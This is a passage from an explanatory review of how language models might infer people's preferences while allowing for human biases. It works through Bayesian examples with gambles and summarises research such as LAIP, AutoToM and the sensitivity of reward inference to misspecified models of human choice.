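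- Changes between the two occasions accounted for 38.8%.

A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the question-specific part. GPT-4.1-mini, which had other information about the person but not that answer, recovered 10%. The earlier answer had an advantage, but the gap shows how much a model can miss about someone even with detailed information.

Repeating a choice also reveals noise that a description of the person leaves out. In the ticket example, if everyone follows the same 70% tendency independently each time, only about 3% of people will make the same choice ten times in a row, whereas everyone will in the population with two firm groups. But people may remember their earlier answers and repeat them. They switched about 19% of the time within Spicer and colleagues' session and 29% of the time over two weeks in the experiment that Kovalenko and colleagues analysed.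 The gambles were different, but if memory explains part of the gap, an observer who repeats questions within one session will overestimate β and read too much into each choice.

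## How would a language model be used to infer preferences, and what does it infer today?

An observer who wants to learn a person's preferences could use a language model in three ways. They could show it the person's choices and ask what the person wants. They could ask it how likely each choice would be if the person wanted one thing or another, and use Bayes' rule to infer what the person wants. Or they could have it write a small program that describes how the person decides, and fit the program's parameters to the choices.

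| Procedure | What the model receives | What it returns | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | The person's choices | What the person wants | Nobody can see what it assumed about mistakes, and it may weigh the evidence badly |
| Predict under each preference | The situation and one candidate preference at a time | The probability of the observed choice | Its predictions may not change correctly with the preference, or the list may leave out the true preference |
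| Write a decision model | A description of the task, often with some of the choices | A program with adjustable settings | Different settings may fit the same choices, and the program may treat a taste as an error |

### Asking directly

Asking a language model directly about a user's preferences takes only a prompt. *Value of Information* (2026) includes one for choosing flights. The prompt shows the model earlier sets of three flights, the flight the user preferred in each, and then a new set. The instruction is "My preferences are fixed; infer them and choose." A second prompt asks for the probability of each preference the user might have about one feature of the flights.

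This approach fits Armstrong's proposal that language models have learned people's shared assumptions about each other, since the model can apply those assumptions without anyone writing them down. But the observer can't check which ones it applied. If the model answers that someone who takes the ticket probably enjoys gambling, that answer could come from assuming that people who only want money rarely take such tickets, from assuming that gambling enthusiasts are common, or from weighing the evidence badly.

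Training can improve how a model weighs evidence. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares language models with an ideal assistant in a similar flight task. The ideal assistant assigns a probability to each set of preferences the user might have and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. But a language model trained to imitate such an assistant would also learn its assumptions about how users choose. If the assistant treated every choice as a reliable sign of preference, the model would probably do the same.

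### Predicting the choice under each preference

A language model that predicts the choice under each preference serves as a rationality model in the strict sense, because it supplies the term P(c | r) in Bayes' rule. The observer would take these steps:

1. List the candidate preferences and give each one a prior probability.
2. For each candidate, describe the situation and a person with that preference, and have the language model give the probability that this person would make the observed choice.
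3. Multiply each of these probabilities by its prior, and divide by the total so that the results add up to one.

Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that someone wants only money and a 20% chance that they also enjoy gambling. The person then takes the ticket over the sure $6. The language model estimates that someone who wants only money would take the ticket with probability 0.6, because people often overweight small chances, and that someone who enjoys gambling would take it with probability 0.9. Then

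P(enjoys gambling | ticket) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27

The choice is weak evidence, so the observer's belief rises only from 0.20 to 0.27. But suppose the language model assumes that people who want money are nearly rational, and puts their chance of taking the ticket at 0.05:

P(enjoys gambling | ticket) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82

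Both versions make the same prediction about people who enjoy gambling and differ only in how often they predict that people who want money will make a mistake. Yet the first leaves the observer doubtful that the person enjoys gambling, while the second leaves the observer nearly convinced. With the first version, the person would have to take about seven tickets before the observer was equally convinced.

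The second version is realistic, since GPT-4o departed from expected value on less than 3% of gambles when it reasoned about people who wanted to maximise dollars. A model that always gives the same answer is even worse, as it implies zero probability that someone who wants money would take the ticket. Seeing a person take one ticket would then permanently rule out that preference, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

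Predicting the overall rate correctly doesn't solve the problem. The first three models below all predict that 66% of people will take the ticket, given the same priors:

| Chance of taking the ticket if the person wants only money | If they enjoy gambling | Predicted overall rate | Belief that a ticket-taker enjoys gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 66% | 0.27 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 66% | 0.20 |
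| 0.80 | 0.10 | 66% | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 22% | 0.82 |

The model in the second row makes the same prediction whatever the person wants, so the observer learns nothing. The model in the third row gets the effect of the preference backwards, so the observer becomes more confident in the wrong answer. A language model is useful here only if its prediction changes by the right amount when the prompt describes a different preference.

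This procedure at least keeps the assumptions visible. Suppose a model, asked directly, gives an 82% chance that someone who takes the ticket enjoys gambling. That figure could come from assuming near-perfect rationality, or from allowing for common mistakes and starting with a 75% prior that a person enjoys gambling. An observer who sets the priors and sees each prediction can tell which assumptions were used and correct any that are wrong.

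The observer also has to put the candidate preferences into words, and "enjoys gambling" leaves out how much. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, someone who gets $3 worth of pleasure from the ticket takes it 88% of the time, while someone who gets $1 worth takes it half the time. A prompt could state the dollar value, but few people write about their tastes that way, so the model would have less relevant text to draw on. The number of candidates also grows quickly. Four features of a flight with ten levels of importance each give 10,000 combinations, and the language model would have to make a prediction for each.

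### Having the model write a decision model

A language model can also write the rationality model as a program. For the ticket problem, the program might calculate each option's value by prospect theory, add a dollar amount g for the pleasure of gambling, and convert the results into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. An ordinary fitting algorithm would then find the values of g, β and the probability distortion γ that best match the person's choices. The observer would keep g as a preference and discard γ as an error.

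Because the fitted program makes the predictions, this procedure may suit a language model that can identify people's biases but estimates their strength poorly. In GeCCo, a similar system described in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), a language model writes theories of behaviour as Python functions and revises them according to how well they predict. According to the article, the search inherits biases from the language model's training data. It might, for instance, favour well-known explanations over better ones that few people have written about.

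*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) uses one agent to propose theories and another to look for places where the best theory so far fails to match the human data. When the agents studied how people judge whether a sequence is random, their programs could include separate settings for each person. Preference inference also needs separate settings, because a helper has to serve a particular person rather than the average one.

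A program can predict behavior well without separating preferences from errors. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) has a language model write open-ended code that describes what someone does, with fewer assumptions about what kind of agent they are. Such a program could contain the rule "if there is a ticket, take it", which may be accurate but doesn't represent what the person wants. The program would then be a coded version of Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner.

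According to *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), methods that generate models automatically often prioritise predictive accuracy over plausibility and over whether the data can determine the model's parameters. The paper introduces DisCo, a system that rejects programs with an invalid structure and removes redundant parameters. On three behavioural tasks, DisCo's programs performed about as well as models designed for each task.

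Removing redundant settings makes a program easier to fit, but it could settle in advance whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake, which preference inference is meant to determine. If the only data are ten ticket purchases, a pleasure in gambling worth $3.74 explains them as well as overweighting small chances does, so one of the two settings is redundant. Removing either leaves the predictions unchanged, but every purchase is then interpreted as a mistake if the pleasure was removed, or as a taste for gambling if the overweighting was.

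The opposite risk is leaving out a limitation that the person really has. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that omits limited planning or inconsistent choice might attribute their effects to preferences. The paper studies language models as the choosers and estimates their preferences together with several such limitations. One parameter, ω, is the probability that the chooser looks only one step ahead on a given decision. Without ω, a chooser who failed to foresee a bad outcome would appear not to mind it.

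### What language models infer from simple choices

Liu and colleagues, who found that language models predicted overly rational choices between gambles, also asked those models to infer preferences directly. They adapted an experiment from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). In that experiment, 85 students sorted cards showing 47 decisions, in each of which someone had chosen an option that included an item called X. The students ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X. For about half of the students, the items were candies. For the rest, the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and the students judged how well the person tolerated X.

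Jern and colleagues compared the students' rankings with those of a rational observer who assumes Boltzmann choice and applies Bayes' rule. They illustrate the calculation with a simplified case in which each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the person, and the observer starts with a 40% belief that X is worth 2:

| The person chose | They passed up | Belief that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 40% |
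| X and A | B | 45% |
| X | A | 51% |
| X | A, or B | 56% |

The first decision is no evidence about the person's preference for X, because they would have received X either way. Choosing X over two alternatives is stronger evidence than choosing it over one.

GPT-4-Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47 decisions at once, so Liu and colleagues had the models compare all 1,081 pairs and ranked the decisions by how many comparisons each one won. They also shuffled the items, options and decisions, which would make it harder for a model to repeat published results. The correlations below compare rankings, and 1 means two rankings are identical. The rational observer here ranks decisions by the average value it infers for X.

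| | GPT-4o and people | GPT-4o and rational observer | People and rational observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candies, with reasoning | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Candies, without reasoning | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Shocks, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Shocks, without reasoning | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

Without reasoning, GPT-4o's candy rankings were closest to a simpler rule (correlation 0.77), which ranks each decision by how surprising it would be to someone who didn't know the person's tastes. That rule makes errors about preferences for X. For example, picking one of four bags that all contain X is fairly surprising, but it reveals nothing about whether the person likes X.

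Liu and colleagues conclude that the models assume people are rational, both when predicting their choices and when interpreting them. People tend to assume this about each other too, which would explain why GPT-4o predicted people's choices poorly but interpreted choices much as people do.

The candy results are weak evidence for the part about interpretation, because many different assumptions lead to nearly the same ranking. When Jern and colleagues replaced the Boltzmann rule with two other rules for how people choose, the correlations with the students' rankings were still 0.97 and 0.96. An observer who assumed that people never make mistakes would also have made similar predictions. The decisions involved no probabilities, delays or temptations, so they would be a poor test of how well a model understands human bias. The decision-makers were also hypothetical, so the experiment measures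 agreement with other observers, not whether anyone inferred a real preference correctly.

The shock results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o's ranking was closer to people's than to the rational observer's, even when the rational observer used the ranking method that suited GPT-4o best (0.74). For 21 of the 39 students, a single feature of the decisions also described their rankings better than the rational observer did, though the best feature varied by student. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may share some of people's shortcuts. If so, a model's direct answers could contain human errors of interpretation as well as human knowledge.

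### When observers allow for bias

People don't assume others are perfectly rational, even in simple cases. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues asked 30 people to compare eight pairs of decisions, including some in which one person had made the same choice more often than the other. If people always chose what they liked best, the repetition would add no information. But participants treated it as stronger evidence of a preference, so they apparently expected choices to be somewhat random, which is close to the Boltzmann assumption.

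The observers in the study by Evans and colleagues also allowed for mistakes in a particular direction. Fifty people saw maps of the person who ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the walk to the café, the person took a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop. Fifty-four percent of the observers concluded that the person preferred the café, close to the 59% from the researchers' program. The margin of error was seven points, so the observers may have been evenly split, but about half of them clearly weren't just counting meals.

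People were most likely to explain a choice by temptation when they had other evidence of what the person wanted. In one experiment, participants had seen earlier walks that suggested the person preferred the café. When the person then set off towards the café but ended up at the doughnut shop, participants rated giving in to temptation as the best of four explanations. Other participants saw a similar walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. They more often said that the person liked that particular doughnut shop or didn't know about a closer one, though one wrote that "the temptation was too much to fight".

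The two studies are compatible because their situations gave observers different reasons to expect a mistake. A person can easily go wrong when walking past a doughnut shop on the way to a healthy lunch, but has no obvious way to do so when choosing between bags of candy. A language model would need to recognise that difference. The experiment with 47 decisions covers only cases like the candy choice, so GPT-4o's result of 0.97 doesn't show whether the model would account for the temptation of the doughnut shop.

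Matching people's judgments is also an imperfect goal, since people can be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues used human inferences as their standard because people are experienced at judging familiar situations, but they wrote that finding another standard was a priority for later work.

### LAIP: predictions from the model, arithmetic from Bayes' rule

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested a system called LAIP that predicts actions under each possible preference. A language model proposes hypotheses about what someone wants and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. The system then combines the estimates using Bayes' rule.

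In the first test, someone walked between rooms to find lunch. They passed an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one and kept going until they could see that the Japanese restaurant was closed. Then they turned back and ate Chinese food. The walk suggests that they wanted Japanese food most and Chinese food second. GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses, which all started at 5%. By the end, the correct one had reached very different probabilities:

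| Method | Probability of the correct preference |
|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% |
| Asking directly, with step-by-step reasoning | 11.9% |
| Asking directly | 1.2% |

Every method used GPT-4o, so the same knowledge was available to each. The model seems to have encoded how a person with each preference would walk, but to have used that knowledge badly when it had to answer all at once.

A second test, with ten walks and seven language models, supports this explanation. None of the models' direct answers correlated significantly with an ideal observer's. When the models did the Bayesian arithmetic themselves, the correlation was significant for only three of the stronger ones. It was significant for all seven when ordinary software did the arithmetic, and reached 0.94 for GPT-4o. It seems better, especially with small models, to ask for the individual predictions than for the conclusion.

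But the ideal observer assumed that people take the most efficient route to their favourite restaurant, apart from a 1% chance of moving to a random room. The correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that GPT-4o's predictions lead to similar conclusions to those of an observer who expects almost no mistakes. In one version of the first test, the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway. Gelpí and colleagues counted three hypotheses as good explanations: the person chose at random, their choice depended on their plans after lunch, or they weren't picky and took what was convenient. None of the three explains the detour as a systematic error.

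Another test came closer to separating choices from preferences. A character called Alice ate four meals, and in three of them something such as illness or a lack of options kept her from having the food she liked. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37.1% to her true preferences, Thai and Indian food. When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave them 4.7%, and gave 62.2% to a preference for plain or comforting food. But Alice's circumstances explain her choices, so the test didn't require LAIP to identify a mistake. Alice was played by another language model, Gemma 2, and real people may choose less predictably.

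LAIP also did well on 300 questions about what someone was looking for in a simulated apartment. With GPT-4 making the predictions, it answered 67.5% correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people.

### AutoToM and the reward for certainty

LAIP's designers decided in advance what it should infer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) introduced AutoToM, which automates more of these decisions. It starts with a simple account of a character's mind and adds goals, beliefs or earlier events if the answer remains unclear. A language model proposes values for each of these and estimates the probabilities that connect them.

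In one of AutoToM's test stories, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her knowledge. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM's first account left out her actions and gave a probability of 50%. AutoToM then added her goal and her actions, which help answer the question because she starts arranging the damaged roses into a bouquet.

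AutoToM averaged 80.9% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses. A version in which people specified what to infer for each benchmark scored 82.7%, so automating those choices reduced accuracy only slightly. Zhang and colleagues note that the language model's estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. That would be a problem for inferring preferences, since an observer might need to distinguish someone who enjoys all gambling from someone who enjoys only long shots.

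AutoToM chooses between accounts of a mind with the score

U = −H − α · n

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of how uncertain it is, n is the number of mental variables in the account, and α is the cost of each one. The score is highest when a simple account gives a confident answer. This works well for stories that contain enough information to settle the question, but it could go wrong when the honest answer is uncertain.

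In the gamble example, the rationality model that allowed for mistakes gave a 27% belief that the person enjoys gambling (entropy 0.59), while the overly rational one gave 82% (entropy 0.47). If AutoToM used its score to choose between them, it would pick the overly rational one, because its answer has lower entropy. It would also penalise any model that included the bias as an extra variable. AutoToM doesn't currently make this choice, because biases aren't among the variables it can add.

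### No tests on biased choosers

None of these tests included a person whose choices were systematically biased. Zhang and colleagues say their approach assumes that the agent acts rationally given its beliefs and goals. The characters can be wrong about the facts, as Kavya is about the roses, but they are assumed to act sensibly on what they believe.

Two related systems have the same limitation. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, trained a small language model on the actions of simulated people searching an apartment, then used it to correct a larger one:

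corrected probability ∝ large model × (trained small model / untrained small model)

where each term is the probability that the model gives to an action. The large model keeps its general knowledge, and the ratio adds what the small model learned. This system answered 81.3% of questions about the simulated people's goals and beliefs correctly, compared with 93.0% for humans. The same formula might let a small model fine-tuned on real human choices correct a larger assistant's excessive rationality, provided that researchers could see the larger model's probabilities. But this system learned from simulated searches, which would not have taught it about human biases.

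Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) built Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis (LIRAS), a system in which a language model writes an explicit model of a situation and the person in it, and separate software works backwards from the person's actions. The software always assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, so the language model supplies the possible goals, beliefs and costs but not the account of how people make mistakes. The system's conclusions were closer to human judgments than those of much larger models that answered directly. Ying and colleagues scored it against human judgments because they thought such questions have no "ground-truth" answer, so the results show that the system agrees with other observers, not that it recovers what someone wanted.

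Researchers have recovered biases from behaviour without language models. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated people who navigated with fading memories and therefore acted on outdated beliefs. From fewer than 100 observations of each simulated person, their method accurately estimated how quickly that person forgot. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies a similar idea to people who overlook parts of their surroundings. Both papers specified the form of the bias in advance, so their methods only had to estimate its strength. A language model would be most useful where nobody has specified the form of the bias, but it would have to supply the right bias as well as the right probabilities.

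## How accurate must the rationality model be?

No language model will predict people's choices perfectly, so preference inference is practical only if small errors in the rationality model cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about this.

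In both, a number θ (or a list of numbers) describes what the person wants, and the observer picks the θ that makes the person's recorded choices most probable. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the observer's model by the KL divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c))

where P(c) is how often the person really makes choice c and Q(c) is the probability the model gives it. This is how far the model's average negative log-likelihood exceeds the best possible score.

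### A small error that reverses the answer

When people choose from a continuous range of options, a very small error in the observer's model can lead to a large error in the inferred θ. For any model, any set of recorded choices and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within a KL divergence of ε from the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the observer's estimate of θ is more than half the largest possible.

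A model of human choice can be accurate on average and still lead to a badly wrong inference, as in this example adapted from Hong and colleagues. A person sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, preferring low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice sees a setting of 0.99 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 are a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann rule predicts to choose a setting within a tiny interval around 0.99, one trillionth of the dial wide. This affects only about six in 10,000 of their choices, so the KL divergence between their actual choice distribution and the Boltzmann one is only 0.012. An observer who knew about this tendency would infer from the same setting that θ is near 0.

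Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly where the observer happens to look. In a larger sample, almost all of the person's choices would be ordinary.

An overconfident model can cause similar trouble with only two options. Suppose people who want only money take a bad gamble once in 1,000 times, but the model predicts once in a million. The KL divergence is just 0.006 because these people take the gamble so rarely. If people who love gambling take it 90% of the time, seeing someone take it should multiply the odds that they love gambling by 900. An observer who relies on the model multiplies them by 900,000. Language models that reason their way to the rational answer are prone to this error.

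### Conditions that keep errors small

The encouraging result needs two conditions. One is that a single θ fits the person's choices best. The other is strong log-concavity, which requires a constant k > 0 such that, for every choice c and any two values θ and θ′,

ln P(c | θ′) ≤ ln P(c | θ) + s · (θ′ − θ) − (k/2) · (θ′ − θ)²

where s is the slope of ln P(c | θ) at θ. In words, the log-probability of each choice, plotted against θ, curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It can therefore have only one peak. Hong and colleagues assume this of both the person and the observer's model, and conclude that

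average squared error in θ ≤ (2/k) · KL

With unlimited data, the model's average log-probability for the person's choices peaks at the inferred θ. At the true θ, this average is below the peak by at most the KL divergence, because no model can give a higher average than the person's real choice rates. The average falls by at least (k/2) times the squared distance from the inferred θ, so if the KL divergence is small, the true θ must be close to the inferred one.

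In the ticket example, let θ be the dollar value of the pleasure someone gets from gambling, somewhere between $0 and $3. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, k is then about 0.105. The person here gets no pleasure from gambling, and the observer's model says that such a person takes the ticket 27% of the time:

| How often the person really takes the ticket | KL divergence | Inferred pleasure | Largest error the bound allows |
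|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0024 | $0.15 | $0.21 |
| 40% | 0.040 | $0.59 | $0.88 |
| 60% | 0.24 | $1.41 | $2.14 |

The bound applies to the squared error, so a model's KL divergence has to become about a hundred times smaller to make the error in dollars ten times smaller.

Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates strong log-concavity. Moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone move up supports two separate ranges of θ. The condition seems natural for a choice between chocolate and vanilla, since raising the value of chocolate should never make someone switch to vanilla. Nobody has established whether a language model's predictions satisfy it when a prompt describes a preference more and more strongly.

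The paper's experiments support the encouraging result. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated their chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. In each case, the error in the inferred reward was small when the KL divergence was small.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them, and inferred the position of the landing pad with a series of models that ranged from a near-optimal player to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurate the inferred position. However, mixing in more of the imitation reduces all of a model's errors together. A language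 model might improve on most problems but stay wrong on the few that show which of two preferences a person has.

### What counts as close

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure reward error with a distance that ignores scale and is zero only when two rewards rank all courses of action identically. They object to using the plain numerical distance between rewards, which can be large even when the rewards differ only in scale. That distance can also be very small when two rewards rank the options in opposite orders, as when one values the ticket one cent above the $6 and the other values it one cent below.

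By that measure, no continuous rationality model, including the Boltzmann rule, can guarantee an accurate reward if its predictions may be off by any amount, however small. In the one-cent case with β = 1, for example, the first person takes the ticket 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the ranking.

A helper that acted on the wrong ranking would cost the person only a cent, but the scale-free distance counts that as a complete failure. However, a near-even split is harmless only if it really reflects a tiny preference.

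Skalse and Abate also found that any error in the assumed discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. At a discount rate of 0.98, gaining $98 on entering a room and losing $100 one step later cancel out. An observer who assumes 0.98 can't tell whether the person's reward includes this pair. At 0.97, the pair is worth $1 a visit, or $1,000 if the amounts are a thousand times larger. Few people have preferences like these, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such reward functions in advance might avoid the problem.

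Skalse and Abate's earlier paper gives a more practical condition for an observer who only needs to know the best course of action. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice will identify it if every action has some chance of being taken and the person's most common action in each situation is the best one for them. The exact probabilities don't matter. The assumption of perfect optimality, by contrast, tolerates no error. The ticket-taker who wants only money breaks the Boltzmann condition because their most common choice is the wrong one.

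### A known bias can help

People's mistakes can make their preferences easier to infer if the observer knows how they err. A perfectly rational person takes the ticket whether gambling is worth $2, $3 or $4 to them, so the observer can't tell these cases apart from their choices. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so the observer can tell the cases apart by how often they take it. *Human irrationality* proves that in some problems, perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it exactly.

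Systematic biases can have the same effect. In the paper's simulation, a driver with one of four possible rewards merged into traffic. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to much the same merge, and an observer who knew how the driver planned could identify the true reward no better than by guessing, at 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward for speed was high enough. With this driver, the observer's score was equivalent to giving the true reward a probability of 50%.

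In small random decision problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality improved inference at some strength. But the researchers picked the best strength for each, and extreme strengths often made inference worse.

Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed reward inference far more than the biases themselves did, and could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For instance, a short-sighted person might settle for a small nearby reward because they never noticed a larger one further off. An observer who assumed Boltzmann choice would conclude that the larger reward was not worth much more to them.

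An approximate account of the bias was often enough. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength frequently beat assuming Boltzmann choice, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. This is encouraging for language models that identify a bias better than they estimate its strength. But these results all came from simulations in which each person had one bias with a simple formula.

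### Too much confidence in the person

A language model that overestimates β, the consistency of a person's choices, makes a more harmful error than one that underestimates it. If the person never makes mistakes, their true reward remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever β is assumed. But if they make a mistake that loses them d in reward, the probability of that choice under their true reward is at most exp(−β · d). For a one-dollar mistake, that limit is 37% if the assumed β is 1 and 0.7% if it is 5. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* therefore recommends underestimating β when in doubt.

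The right β also depends on how people express their preferences. The paper simulated demonstrations of a task, comparisons between two examples, and interventions to stop a robot partway. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were consistent, but comparisons were more informative when people were inconsistent, so a wrong β could also lead the observer to request the wrong kind of feedback. In a study with seven people, the controls for demonstrations were slippery and the comparisons were easy. Fitting β to each person's choices under known rewards improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons.

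In the simulations, when people were extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model could match their behaviour almost perfectly. But every candidate reward matched it about equally well, so the close fit was no use for inferring the reward.

### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because the flashy packet is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

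In simulated grid worlds, Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward a robot lost by assuming the wrong set of options. The average loss was close to zero when the person's best option was in both sets. When only the robot's set included the best option, the result depended on what else the person could choose:

| The person's options | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| All among those the robot assumed | 0.23 | 1.6 |
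| Some unknown to the robot | 2.06 | 24.7 |

In the second case, the person may pick the less bad of two options, and the robot may never learn about the other one. One simulated person chose a long path through lava because their only alternative was slightly worse. The robot compared this path only with shorter ones that had less lava, so it inferred that the person preferred long paths and lava.

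A prompt that lists every product on a shelf can lead a language model to make the peanut mistake. To avoid it, the model would have to predict what the shopper noticed as well as what they preferred.

### Hidden differences and people who are still learning

Even a large difference in value can produce a near-even split in choices if people rarely notice it. In Xing's model, a person's log-odds of picking the better option equal attention multiplied by the difference in value. If that product is 0.1, identifying the better option with 95% reliability takes at least 324 comparisons. Halving the attention quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

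Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. If one scale of quality explained the votes, then for any three models A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A would add up to zero. Across 15,001 votes on 32 models, inconsistency of this kind made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. The votes came from many people asking different questions, which could also explain the excess over chance.

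The best single scale still predicted the votes almost perfectly, losing only 0.0034 bits per comparison. But the loss can be just as small when the ranking is wrong, as in Xing's three-item example. Suppose people pick the best item over each of the others 52% of the time, and the second over the third 60% of the time. The standard fit then loses about 0.0032 bits per comparison but ranks the second-best item first. Nothing suggests that Chatbot Arena's ranking is wrong, but the small loss can't rule out an error.

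When someone is still learning what they like, how much an observer can learn about their preferences depends on the mistakes they keep making. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero, an observer can identify that option by assuming the person wants whatever they chose last. But someone who always picks the same film might love it or might like all films equally, so the observer can't learn how much they value the others. If the person settles into Boltzmann choice, they keep picking lesser options at rates that reflect how much they value them. The observer can then recover the whole reward function from how often the person chooses each option.

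### The errors that matter

A language model's average score on a dataset doesn't show whether its errors would make an observer confuse one preference with another. Suppose, as before, that people who want only money take the ticket 60% of the time and people who enjoy gambling take it 90% of the time, and that each choice is independent. Two language models predict these rates:

| | Real rate | Model A | Model B |
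|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the ticket if they want only money | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Takes the ticket if they enjoy gambling | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Average KL divergence | 0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Model A has the better average, but it can mislead an observer about what a person wants. If someone who wants only money takes 60 tickets in 100 choices, an observer who starts from even odds and uses model A would put the odds at about 1,200 to one that this person enjoys gambling. The same observer using model B would be almost certain that the person wants only money, and would usually be right about people who enjoy gambling too.

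What matters over a long series of choices is whether, for every preference r and every rival preference s,

KL(P_r, Q_r) < KL(P_r, Q_s)

where P_r is how people with preference r really choose, and Q_r and Q_s are the model's predictions for people with each preference. The model's prediction for someone's true preference has to be closer to their behaviour than its prediction for any rival. The right side minus the left is the average evidence that each choice adds for the true preference, in natural-log units. If it is negative, more data makes the observer surer of the wrong answer. For people who want only money, model A's two divergences are 0.38 and 0.31, so it fails. Had it predicted a rate for them anywhere between 23% and 90%, it would have passed.

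When there are only a few choices, the strength of the evidence matters as well. Someone who takes the $6 should make the observer four times as confident, in odds, that they want only money (0.4/0.1). Model A multiplies the odds by 8 and model B by 75, so model B would often mislead an observer who saw one choice. The measure for this is the error in the log-likelihood ratio,

ln(Q(c | r) / Q(c | s)) − ln(P(c | r) / P(c | s))

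which is zero when the model gives a choice exactly the right weight as evidence between r and s.

Some wrong inferences do no harm, because the helper would do the same thing anyway. Regret measures the harm directly:

regret = r(best option for the person) − r(option the helper picks)

where r is the person's true reward. In the earlier table, inferring 15 or 59 cents of pleasure from gambling causes no regret, since the helper still takes the $6. Inferring $1.41 makes it take the ticket, which costs the person an average of $1 a round. The switch comes when the person takes the ticket more than half the time, just as Skalse and Abate's condition implies.

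Regret depends on the decisions the helper will face, so a reward that is accurate enough for this ticket may not be accurate enough for the next one. Regret should also be reported separately for people with different preferences. If 80% of people want only money and the rest get $3 worth of pleasure from gambling, a helper that always takes the $6 has an average regret of 40 cents a round, but the people who enjoy gambling lose $2 a round and the others lose nothing.

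## How can the idea be tested without circularity?

A test of what language models know about human error is circular if its set-up supplies the answer. The model may have read the results during training, or the researchers may have fitted it to choices like the ones they score it on. The people who decided what the participants really wanted may also share the model's assumptions. Separately, a test that scores only predicted actions shows nothing about preferences.

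### Results the model has already read

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies*, require that a model's training data include no earlier data from the experiment being simulated, because the model might simply repeat them. They acknowledged that this is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model on an enormous amount of text. The choices13k gambles fail this requirement for most assistants, since Peterson and colleagues described the dataset in 2021.

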